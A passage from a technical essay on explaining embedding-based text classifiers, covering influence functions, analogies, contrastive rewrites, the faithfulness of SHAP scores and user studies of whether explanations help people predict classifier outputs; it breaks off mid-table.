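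*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes another drawback, that the method uses only the network's last layer. This matters less with a frozen encoder, because only the head was trained on these texts. But a sum over these texts cannot show how the encoder's own training data shaped the embeddings.

### What happens without a training text

A training text's contribution to the score differs from the effect of removing that text. If the training data include two copies of a review, deleting one makes the retrained head fit the remaining copy less well. That copy's weight grows, so the new text's score may barely change.

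The influence of a training text on a prediction is how much the prediction would change if a developer removed the text and retrained the classifier. Influence functions estimate this without retraining. Removing text $i$ changes the weights by about $H^{-1}g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of text $i$'s loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. This changes the score of a new text with embedding $e$ by about $e\cdot H^{-1}g_i$.

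Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, compared such estimates with actual retraining for logistic heads on frozen embeddings, including 512-dimensional BERT embeddings of film reviews. The estimates were good when there were many more texts than dimensions, but too small when the two numbers were closer. On an image dataset, they were also too small when the penalty was weak. Dividing each text's estimate by $1-h_i$ largely fixed this, where

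$$h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,e_i^\top H^{-1} e_i$$

measures how strongly the head depends on that one text. If $h_i$ is 0.01, the correction hardly matters, but if it is 0.5, the estimate doubles. A developer can also check the most important estimates directly, since retraining a linear head takes seconds.

Influence is much harder to estimate when the encoder trains together with the head. The theory assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely the case for deep networks. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting values and the order of the data are random. These differences can hide the effect of removing one text, so they propose predicting how the distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the data. A logistic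 head with a squared penalty, trained alone, doesn't vary between runs in this way because its loss has only one minimum.

Experiments confirm that influence estimates are of limited use for language models. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained models with and without the texts that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, so they could check that the models had learned it from those texts. The examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

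Nearest neighbours can do about as well as influence functions with much less computation. For 50 texts, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 500 training texts that each method ranked highest, retrained BERT, and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. On film-review sentences, it fell by 0.54 with nearest neighbours, 0.53 with influence functions, and 0.02 when random texts were removed. On the sentence-pair task, influence functions did better, with a fall of 0.41 compared with 0.31 for the best neighbour method. These influence functions used only the last layer, which took less than a hundredth of a second per text. Including the top five layers took about five minutes.

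Even a correct influence ranking can be a poor guide to which examples to show. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, measured how well a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients reproduces the gradient of the text to be explained. With ten examples, the most influential ones scored below −20 decibels, random ones −2.6, and those sharing the most words with the text +22. A score of −20 means that the squared error is 100 times that of guessing zero. Such a large error is possible only if the chosen examples have much longer gradients than the text, which fits earlier findings that influence functions tend to pick the same few outliers for every text. Schoenegger and Roth caution that their score measures relevance, not faithfulness.

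### In what respect two texts are alike

A neighbour or an influential example shows that two texts are alike, but not in what respect. Hüllermeier argues that a user who can't see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation for the other. Opitz and colleagues list several things a similarity score can mix together, such as meaning, relatedness, and word overlap. The encoder's measure of similarity can also differ from the reader's judgement, as when it places a sentence right next to its negation.

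*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) looks for the smallest set of features that would have to change to change the classification. For an image of a handwritten digit, these were 13 of 784 pixels, which a person can look at. For a text embedding, the features would be dimensions, so the reader would see only unnamed numbers.

Word-pair contributions are more readable, but they show only which words match. Opitz and colleagues describe an encoder called S3BERT that divides its embeddings into parts for different aspects of meaning, such as negation or the focus of a sentence, and gives each aspect its own similarity score. "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have an overall similarity of 0.76, which is raised by their shared concepts and lowered by the different numbers. Someone must choose the aspects in advance and train the encoder for them, and a residual part of the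 embedding belongs to none of them.

Explanation by analogy uses more examples to show how cases are alike. In Hüllermeier's example, the manager of a journal rated B wonders why it didn't get an A. Pointing to a similar B journal may not convince her, because she can't tell how similar two journals must be to get the same rating. An analogy uses three other journals. The first, rated A, publishes 100 more articles a year than the second, rated B, and is otherwise the same. The third, also rated A, publishes 100 more than hers and is otherwise the same as hers. The manager learns that 100 more articles a year can make the difference between a B and an A.

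Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, turned this idea into a method for sentence encoders. Given two sentences $x_1$ and $x_2$, it searches a dataset for other pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ that are about the same distance apart and that differ in a similar way, which means that

$$1-\cos\bigl(\phi(z_2)-\phi(z_1),\ \phi(x_2)-\phi(x_1)\bigr)$$

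is small, where $\phi$ is an embedding. It also prefers pairs that differ from one another, so that accidental similarities stand out less.

In one example, two long sentences about logging and fishing were 0.19 apart, and only one of them mentioned a "dolphin scheme". The method's analogy was a pair of sentences about Singapore's trade with the United States that were 0.21 apart, only one of which called Singapore a small city-state. In each pair, the two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but one includes some extra context. Readers have to work this out themselves, and some analogies are poor. For a pair of sentences about a man playing a harp and a man playing a keyboard, the second-best analogy was "Women are running" and "Two women are running".

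The method explains a distance rather than a classification, but an analyst could use it to show why a neighbour counts as close. Ramamurthy and colleagues also found in a user study that analogies helped people estimate the encoder's similarity scores.

### The same text with another label

A contrastive rewrite changes a text just enough for the classifier to give it another label. Because the two texts are nearly identical, a reader can easily see the difference. The explanation also can't be wrong about the two labels, because the classifier has labeled both versions.

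Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, produce such rewrites in four steps:

1. An attribution method such as Integrated Gradients finds the most important words.
2. The method masks some of these words or inserts masks next to them, and BERT suggests words to fill the gaps.
3. The classifier and 42 separate topic classifiers score each candidate.
4. The method prefers candidates that change the label, read fluently, stay close to the original, and clearly change at least one topic but not many.

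In the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders", CAT replaced "file" with "tax", which changed the label from science and technology to business. CAT also listed entertainment and politics as added topics and cryptography as a removed topic.

The topics are meant to help because many different rewrites can change the same label. The label of "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" changes to business news if "jobs" replaces "technologies" or if "investment" replaces "time". Chemmengath and colleagues find the first change more informative. However, the topics come from classifiers trained on other data, so they describe how the text changed, not what the classifier being explained computes. In one sentence pair, CAT replaced "break" with "lawn" and reported that the topic "electronics" had been removed, but that is unlikely to be why the label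 changed.

On news headlines, CAT changed the label every time by editing about a fifth of the words. An earlier method, GYC, changed the label for 42 percent of the headlines and made larger edits. Another, MICE, also changed the label every time, but its edits were about twice as large as CAT's.

Participants in two user studies, with 37 and 38 people, rated the explanations for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understandability. CAT received the best ratings on all four, ahead of GYC, MICE and a version of CAT without topics. When asked which class the classifier had given each headline, participants answered more accurately with CAT than with GYC or MICE. They always saw an explanation, so the studies did not measure their accuracy with the headline alone.

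Newer methods have a language model rewrite the whole text. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) lets the model revise a failed rewrite several times, using feedback such as the classifier's confidence or SHAP scores for the words. With Llama 3.3 70B and a BERT classifier, the best version changed the label of every film review and 97.5 percent of news articles. The rewritten film reviews stayed close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but the news articles averaged only 0.46. Changing a news article's label may require changing its subject, and a reader then can't tell which of the many changes mattered.

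A rewrite also isn't guaranteed to be the smallest one possible. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how much of the original text remains, but warns that this doesn't rule out a smaller edit. Chemmengath and colleagues give the same warning about CAT, because the complexity of the classifiers makes the optimisation problem non-convex. A search can therefore settle on an edit that is better than similar ones but isn't the smallest overall.

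## Whether an explanation describes the classifier or only the text

A contrastive rewrite at least comes with two labels that the classifier gave. Other explanations may describe the text correctly but not the classifier. If a filter accepts a review of chocolate bars "because it mentions a snack", a reader can check that the review mentions a snack, but not that this is why the filter accepted it.

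*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against confusing plausible explanations, which convince people, with faithful ones, which describe how the model reasons. In its example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. The paper also argues that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would have to know already how the model reasons, and then they wouldn't need an explanation.

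### Same labels, different reasons

A developer can test a kind of explanation by replacing the classifier with one that gives the same labels for different reasons. If the explanation can't change, it isn't about those reasons. Suppose every review of the chocolate bars in a shop's data contains both "snack" and "tasting", and no other review contains either word. Filter A looks only for "snack" and filter B only for "tasting":

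| Words in the text | Filter A | Filter B | In the shop's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | accepts | accepts | yes |
| Neither | flags | flags | yes |
| Only "snack" | accepts | flags | no |
| Only "tasting" | flags | accepts | no |

The filters agree on all the shop's reviews. But to score the words in a review that contains both "snack" and "tasting", SHAP also runs each filter with one of those words masked. If accepting counts as 1 and flagging as 0, "snack" scores 1 and "tasting" scores 0 for filter A, and the scores are reversed for filter B. Contrastive rewrites also differ between the filters, because deleting "snack" is enough to change A's label but not B's.

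Scores for embedding dimensions can also change, since they depend on the head's weights. Concept contributions can change too, even though the amount of each concept in the text stays the same. If the heads are linear, the weights on the training texts must also change, because the head's weights equal the weighted sum of those texts' embeddings.

Both filters accept the same reviews, so a list of frequent terms would be the same for both. The nearest neighbours would also be the same if the filters share an encoder. If the encoders differ, the neighbours can differ even when every label is the same.

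To run the test on a real classifier, the developer could add a marker word to all the training texts of one class and train a second head on them. On texts where the two heads agree, explanations of the second head should point to the marker if that head relies on it. SHAP's sampling alone causes some variation in the explanations, so she should first compare two runs on the same classifier. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because meaningless numbers computed from the head's weights would pass too.

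Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a formal version of this idea. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that a developer might have trained, $f$ the actual model, and $E(f,x)$ its explanation for the input $x$. They compare two sets:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} = \{g\in\mathcal F : g(x)=f(x)\}, \qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}} = \{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x)=E(f,x)\}.$$

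One way to test whether an explanation describes the classifier is to compare two sets of models. The first set contains every model that gives the same output for the input $x$, and the second contains only those that would also get the same explanation. If the two sets are equal, the explanation rules out no models beyond those the output already rules out, and Günther and colleagues call it trivial. Any explanation computed without the model is trivial in this sense, however sensible it sounds. An explanation that only repeats the output is also trivial, even though it is accurate.

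### Explanations written from the label

Novoa-Paradela and colleagues asked GPT-3 to explain their classifier's decisions without giving it access to the classifier. They first told GPT-3 that the model had been trained to check Amazon reviews, and that it labels a review as normal if it is about the given product, and as an anomaly if it is about a different product or too generic. Each later request contained only the product, the review and the label.

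One of the reviews, labeled normal, was "delish and filling - perfect for breakfast or a mid day snack". GPT-3's explanation was that the classifier had probably accepted it because it mentions positive attributes of chocolate bars, and that the decision was correct. This is a reasonable guess at why a person would accept the review. However, the classifier accepts a review when its autoencoder reconstructs the review's embedding well, and GPT-3's prompt mentions neither embeddings nor reconstruction.

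Filters A and B would therefore get the same explanation, apart from random differences in wording. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 has no direct information about the model, but suggest that its consistent and intuitive answers can still help readers. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly warn that training a component to write explanations using human examples favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

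Even when a model writes its own explanation, much of it may be about the task rather than the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had language models answer questions about a passage with step-by-step reasoning. Another language model then predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Seeing Llama 3's reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points when the predicted answers were Llama 3's, and by an average of 18.2 points when they were another model's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, not about Llama 3.

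An explanation based only on a classifier's outputs can still be useful if it draws on enough of them. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) trained a linear model on word frequencies to imitate a BERT classifier that detects fake hotel reviews. The linear model's word weights helped people edit reviews in ways that lowered BERT's confidence. A list of frequent terms also summarises many decisions, whereas GPT-3 was given only one label at a time.

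### When explanations should stay the same

Many tests of faithfulness assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg describe it, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions. Zafar and colleagues relied on this assumption when they expected matching explanations from two training runs with the same predictions. The assumption seems to contradict the same-labels test, which SHAP passed because it explained filters A and B differently. Under this assumption, SHAP would fail for the same reason.

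The two standards are compatible if the second applies only to classifiers that agree on every possible text. Filters A and B disagree about a text that contains only "snack", so there is a difference to explain. Scores for embedding dimensions fail even this narrower standard because they differ between a classifier and its rotated copy. SHAP scores for words meet it because they depend only on the classifier's outputs.

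*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that even a ranking of features cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features nearly duplicate each other. The proof was checked in the proof assistant Lean. If two dimensions are nearly equal, heads with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) make almost the same predictions, but a faithful ranking puts the first dimension on top for one head and the second for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both heads is either wrong about one of them or incomplete because it leaves the dimensions tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over several trained models. The average is more stable, but it describes the group of models and not the one that made the decision.

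### What SHAP scores leave open

An explanation method can run the classifier thousands of times and still leave basic questions about it unanswered. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods whose scores are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output and an average or reference output. They are linear if each feature's score for a sum of models is the sum of its scores for the individual models.

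Suppose two models each take a single feature, whose value is 3 in the input being explained and 0 and 2 in the background data. The first model outputs the feature's value unchanged. The second gives the same outputs at 0, 2 and 3, but peaks at 2.5 and is falling at 3. Both outputs average 1 over the background, so SHAP gives the feature a score of 2 in both models. Yet a slight increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

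The theorem covers any rule for deciding from the scores whether the output rises or falls. If the rule recognises a rise with probability $s$, then in the worst case it recognises a fall with probability at most $1-s$, which is no better than random guessing. The same limit applies to detecting whether a model ignores a feature and to finding a change that would alter its decision.

The theorem requires a moderately rich class of possible models, and neural networks are easily rich enough. The example also requires background values far enough from 3 for the second model to bend between them and 3. A linear head can't bend, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Because the theorem is about the worst case, it doesn't show that SHAP is misleading about every network.

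Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. A customer who wants to know whether the filter would still accept her review without "snack" can delete the word and run the filter again, though the result doesn't show how other edits would affect the decision.

Günther and colleagues reach a related result by asking how much an explanation narrows down the model's behaviour on other inputs. They measure the flexibility of a set of models by how well it can fit random labels:

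$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E\Bigl[\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Bigr],$$

where the $x_i$ are random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$. SHAP scores are informative about decision trees of limited depth when $n$ is large enough, but not about trees of unlimited depth.

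When SHAP uses background values, an input's scores depend only on the classifier's average output and its outputs for points that share at least one coordinate with the input. Embeddings of different texts almost never share a coordinate, so a sufficiently deep decision tree could give any labels to a sample of other texts without changing the scores of the text being explained. Günther and colleagues conclude that developers should also guarantee something about the model, such as its simplicity, or show that the explanation stays similar for nearby inputs.

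### A zero score for the only feature that matters

A developer who prunes dimensions with low average SHAP scores faces a more practical danger. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that a feature can score zero on all the data although the model depends on it. They constructed an example with data on a ring. The smaller one here is invented, and its first four rows are equally common and also serve as the background:

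| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | In the data? | Output | SHAP 1 | SHAP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | no | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | no | −7 | −4 | −3 |

In the data, feature 1 alone determines the output, yet SHAP attributes the output entirely to feature 2. For the first row, setting feature 1 to 0 before feature 2 is set raises the average output by 1, because SHAP's average includes the output of 7 from a combination that never occurs. Setting feature 1 after feature 2 lowers the output by 1, so the two effects cancel out and feature 1 scores zero. A developer who deleted feature 1 because of its zero scores could no longer tell the first three rows apart.

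Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the scores. The last two rows then also occur, and the average absolute score of feature 1 rises from 0 to 0.5. They proved that if a feature's average computed this way is small, removing the feature has little effect on the predictions. With embeddings, the shuffled rows are mostly vectors that no text produces, so the method may keep some dimensions that matter only for those vectors.

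### Texts with words missing

SHAP on tokens always runs the classifier on strings that the encoder can read, but many of them are unlike anything in its training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves a bare mask token, which never occurred during this training. The word's score is the difference between the output for the word and the output for the mask. The output for the mask depends largely on the model's random starting weights and training settings, not on anything it learned about sentiment, so the score reflects factors that readers don't expect to influence an explanation.

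Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove a token: deleting it, replacing its vector with zeros, replacing it with a special token, averaging over plausible substitutes, and hiding it from the model's attention layers. Some produced less unusual inputs than others, but training the model on incomplete texts helped much more. For each training text, they added a copy that had the same label but only 5 to 50 percent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

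If the encoder is frozen, a developer could train only the head on embeddings of incomplete texts. The head would then learn to classify them, although the encoder might still represent them strangely. In either case, the explanations describe the retrained classifier, not the original one.

### Deletion tests of faithfulness

The most common tests of word scores also remove words. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $f_{\hat y}$ the classifier's confidence in it, the two standard measures are

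$$\text{sufficiency} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(\text{top words only}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(\text{all other words}).$$

Suppose a filter accepts a review with a confidence of 0.90. Its confidence is 0.80 with only the two highest-scoring words left, and 0.30 with those two words removed. Sufficiency is then 0.10 (lower is better) and comprehensiveness is 0.60 (higher is better). Hase and colleagues average each measure over several shares of words, from 5 to 50 percent.

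These tests have the same problem with unnatural texts. Hase and colleagues cite an earlier objection that confidence may fall because the text is strange, not because information is missing. They reply that, for a single trained model, removing the words clearly caused the fall. They object instead that the size of the fall partly reflects the random factors described above.

The tests can also miss a word's effect when another word in the text has the same effect. If a filter accepts any review that contains "snack" or "tasting", deleting one of them from a review that contains both doesn't change the result. Jacovi and Goldberg note that word-by-word scores rely on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently, which isn't true here.

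One can also search directly for the words that score best on the test. Hase and colleagues gave all methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, the same amount of computation. Only their own search method, Parallel Local Search, consistently did better than random search, and it beat the second-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. A high score therefore shows that removing certain words has a large effect, but it does not fully explain the decision.

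*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes newer versions of the tests. Some weaken the tokens' vectors instead of deleting the tokens, which makes the inputs less unnatural. Others rescale the results so that researchers can compare models and texts. Without rescaling, if a classifier's confidence never falls below 0.6, its explanations would tend to look worse on comprehensiveness and better on sufficiency than those of a classifier whose confidence can fall to zero.

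Sun still calls validating faithfulness an open problem. In one study in the thesis, highlighted words that scored well on faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of whether a language model had used the context in its prompt. In another study, on written reasoning, training a model to improve one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve others.

Some researchers instead compare the highlighted words with those that people marked as relevant. Arora and colleagues point out that this measures only plausibility. A faithful explanation would score lower if the classifier relied on a word that no person would consider relevant.

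Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation can be completely faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of texts. For example, word scores might be faithful enough for short film reviews but too crude for questions about long documents.

### Whether SHAP or the embedding is to blame

The explanations differ in what they can claim even when the developer computes them correctly:

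| Explanation | What it can claim |
|---|---|
| Scores for dimensions | How the head's output divides among its coordinates, compared with a background |
| Scores for words | How the output responds when words are missing, for one way of removing them |
| Concept contributions | How much each direction adds to a linear head's output, with the names and the residual still to check |
| Nearest neighbours | Which texts the encoder places close to this one |
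| Contributions of training texts | How a linear head's score is built up from the texts it was trained on |
| Contrastive rewrites | That a particular edit changes the label |
| Frequent terms | Which words are typical of the texts that the classifier accepts |
| Text by a language model without access | A reason that would fit the label |

With a linear head, the embedding is to blame for the lack of insight. If a coordinate's value differs from its average, anyone can recover its weight from its SHAP score:

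$$w_j = \frac{\phi_j}{x_j - \mathbb E[X_j]}.$$

The scores for a single text are therefore normally enough to reconstruct the whole head and compute its output for any other embedding. They contain as much information about the head as any explanation could, but a reader learns nothing from them that she could put into words. Using Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP wouldn't change this. It would help to replace the embedding coordinates with answers to named questions, provided the answers are accurate.

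When the head is a random forest or a neural network, SHAP itself also causes part of the problem. Its scores depend on vectors that no text produces, and even if the inputs had names, the scores would not show how the head behaves near the text's embedding. When SHAP scores words instead, the embedding's unnamed axes no longer matter, and the remaining problems come from masking words and reducing all their interactions to one number per word.

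## Whether explanations help people predict the classifier

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if it teaches readers nothing about the classifier. Researchers test this by asking people to predict the classifier's output on new texts. In most studies, explanations have improved these predictions little or not at all. The largest improvements come from studies that showed participants an explanation of the same text they were judging, which can reveal the classifier's output.

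### A test with chocolate-bar reviews

Novoa-Paradela and colleagues tested explanations of their embedding-based filter for chocolate-bar reviews on 241 students and staff of their university. The participants predicted the filter's decisions on the same 10 reviews twice, first after seeing 20 other reviews without explanations and then after seeing those 20 with explanations. The researchers reminded them several times to predict the filter's decision rather than give their own opinion.

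The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One saw frequent terms, another saw words chosen by SHAP, and the third saw explanations that GPT-3 wrote without access to the filter. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. The last column is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of people, for example 13.8/√89 ≈ 1.5 for SHAP.

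| Explanation | People | Before | After | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent terms | 78 | 76.2 | 72.8 | −3.4 | 1.4 |
| SHAP | 89 | 72.4 | 71.9 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 | 77 | 69.7 | 70.1 | +0.4 | 1.6 |

(The groups add up to 244, three more than the reported total of 241. The discrepancy is too small to affect the standard errors noticeably.)

A change of less than about two standard errors is hard to distinguish from chance, so SHAP and GPT-3 had no detectable effect. The fall in the terms group is 2.4 standard errors, but the terms may not have caused it. This group was 6.5 points ahead of the GPT-3 group before anyone saw an explanation. Because the assignment was random, that lead was probably luck. A group that scores high by luck tends to score lower the next time. The effects of the terms and of GPT-3 differ by 3.8 points, less than twice the standard error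 of that difference (2.2). Novoa-Paradela and colleagues likewise conclude that the results don't favour any of the three methods.

The study could have missed a small benefit. Each person made only ten predictions, so one more correct answer raised their score by 10 points. If every participant had a 73 percent chance of being right on each review, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 14 points, about as much as the researchers measured. A group of about 80 people would usually reveal an effect of 4 points or more, but not a smaller one. The study also had no group that saw the 20 reviews twice without explanations, so boredom or fatigue could have offset a benefit.

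Participants in the natural sciences improved by 4.5 points, while the averages for the other four fields fell slightly. But there were only 33 natural scientists, so the standard error is 2.4 points, and with five fields to compare, one could easily stand out by chance.

The SHAP group saw only the five most influential words of each review. The researchers simplified the explanations because many participants had never seen SHAP. The result applies to short lists of words, and doesn't show how well people would predict the classifier from scores for every word or for embedding dimensions.

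### Why easy tasks hide the effect of explanations

Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suggest that participants did well from the start because they could solve the task themselves. Most people can tell whether a review is about chocolate bars, and a good filter usually gives the same answer.

Suppose a classifier labels nine out of ten texts correctly, and a participant always knows the correct label. She will match the classifier 90 percent of the time without knowing anything about how it works. An explanation can only help her with the remaining tenth, where the classifier is wrong. If explanations teach her to predict half of those mistakes, her accuracy rises by just 5 points. The effect would be much larger if the researchers chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them:

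| Share of test texts the classifier gets wrong | Always giving the correct label | Also predicting half of the mistakes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent | 5 points |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 25 points |

The participant has learned the same thing in both rows. The second test makes that learning easier to detect, but with ordinary texts the explanations would help by less than the 25 points seen in that test.

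The easy task only partly explains the result with chocolate bars, since participants started at about 73 percent and had room to improve. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues mention two other possible reasons: some reviews were ambiguous, and some participants seem to have judged the reviews by their own criteria despite the reminders. Good explanations should have helped with the ambiguous reviews, where the filter's decision is hardest to guess.

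Prior knowledge can also make explanations look more informative than they are. *RankSHAP* (2024) tested word scores for search models with 30 participants, who saw sets of five short passages with bar charts of the scores. They had to rank the passages as the search model did and guess the query. The paper suggests that participants may have relied on their existing beliefs about the topics. Comparing groups is more informative than one group's accuracy, because all groups can use the same prior knowledge. Participants who saw RankSHAP's scores did at least 30.9 percent better than those who saw scores from other methods.

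### Predictions for tables and film reviews

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their test so that participants couldn't succeed just by giving the correct label. Each classifier was right on about half of the test items, and participants knew this. One classifier judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and the other used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers.

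The study used two kinds of test. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and then predicted the classifier's output for new items, which came without explanations. They did this twice, first without explanations for the examples and then with them. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an item with the classifier's output and predicted the output for an altered version. If they were given an explanation, it was for the original item.

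The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The first two columns of numbers combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine texts and tables. Anchor finds a few words or values that nearly guarantee the prediction. The boundary method changes an item step by step until its label changes.

| Explanation | Texts | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
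|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two changes were statistically significant: LIME on tables (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even these are uncertain because the researchers made so many comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower about 13 percent of the time, and one of 0.032 or lower about 28 percent. The margins of error are also wide, at 8 to 13 points in either direction, so some of the explanations for texts could still help considerably.

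LIME helped people with tables, which have named inputs like those that made scores useful in the pump example. Its word scores hardly helped, even though words are also easy to read. One possible reason is that every row of a table has the same columns, such as age and education, so what a participant learns about one person applies to the next. By contrast, a word that mattered in one film review may not appear in any of the test reviews.

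One example from the counterfactual test shows when word scores help. The classifier rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment". LIME had given positive scores to "funny" and "moment", which suggested that the label would stay the same. Of the six participants who had LIME or prototypes, three correctly predicted that it would before seeing the explanations, and five did afterwards.

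In the other example, the classifier also labeled the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" changed the label to negative. LIME had given all three words scores below 0.04, so its explanation did not indicate that replacing them would matter. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted the label correctly after seeing explanations.

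Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples when they made their predictions. This could explain why prototypes seemed to help in the counterfactual test, where participants had the explanation in front of them, but not in the forward test.

### Editing texts to change the prediction

Arora and colleagues changed the task and what participants could do. They chose genuine and fake hotel reviews because people can hardly tell them apart. People are right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 89.8 percent for the study's BERT classifier. Participants therefore had few preconceptions about what the classifier should do. To make remembering easier, the researchers gave them one test review after every two training reviews.

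For each of 30 reviews, participants guessed the classifier's label. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident in its label, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We". They saw the classifier's new output after each edit and made an average of 7.5 edits per review. Participants saw the explanations only during training, after they had guessed the label.

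There were 173 participants, about 25 in each group. The table shows the results for BERT. The last two columns show results for the test reviews, which participants edited without seeing explanations.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses (percent) | Labels changed by editing (percent) | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
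| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| Word weights of a linear imitation | 60.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| The same weights and a list of cue words | 55.7 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved participants' guesses, even when the classifier was a linear model based on word frequencies. Participants who saw that model's actual weights were right 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for those who didn't. A simple model with a faithful explanation can still be hard to predict, perhaps because a review contains too many words for people to weigh in their heads.

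Editing requires less knowledge, since knowing one or two words that affect the output may be enough. Integrated Gradients helped participants edit while they could see its highlights, but this advantage disappeared in the test. The list of cue words still helped in the test. It showed the 20 words that counted most towards each class in the linear model, which was trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews and gave the same label as BERT for 88.2 percent of them. Compared with no explanation, the cue words and weights together increased the fall in confidence by an estimated 14.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). The weights without the list may also have helped, but the evidence is weaker.

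A short list that applies to every review is probably easier to remember than highlights that change with each review. If so, the weights of named concepts should also be easier to remember, because a linear head uses the same weights for every text. No one seems to have tested this by having people edit texts.

The cue words helped even though they came from a model that imitates BERT. They would be less useful to someone who wants to know why BERT rejected her own review, because the two models classify about one review in eight differently.

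### Explanations that give away the answer

Some studies report much larger improvements. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, a classifier that learns 20 concepts along with its task. During training, a language model checks whether the concepts make sense. The researchers then asked 24 people to predict the outputs for 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, first without and then with explanations. The table shows their accuracy in percent for ECO-Concept and three other methods that also find concepts without labelled examples of them.

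| Explanation | Beer reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7 | 83.3 |
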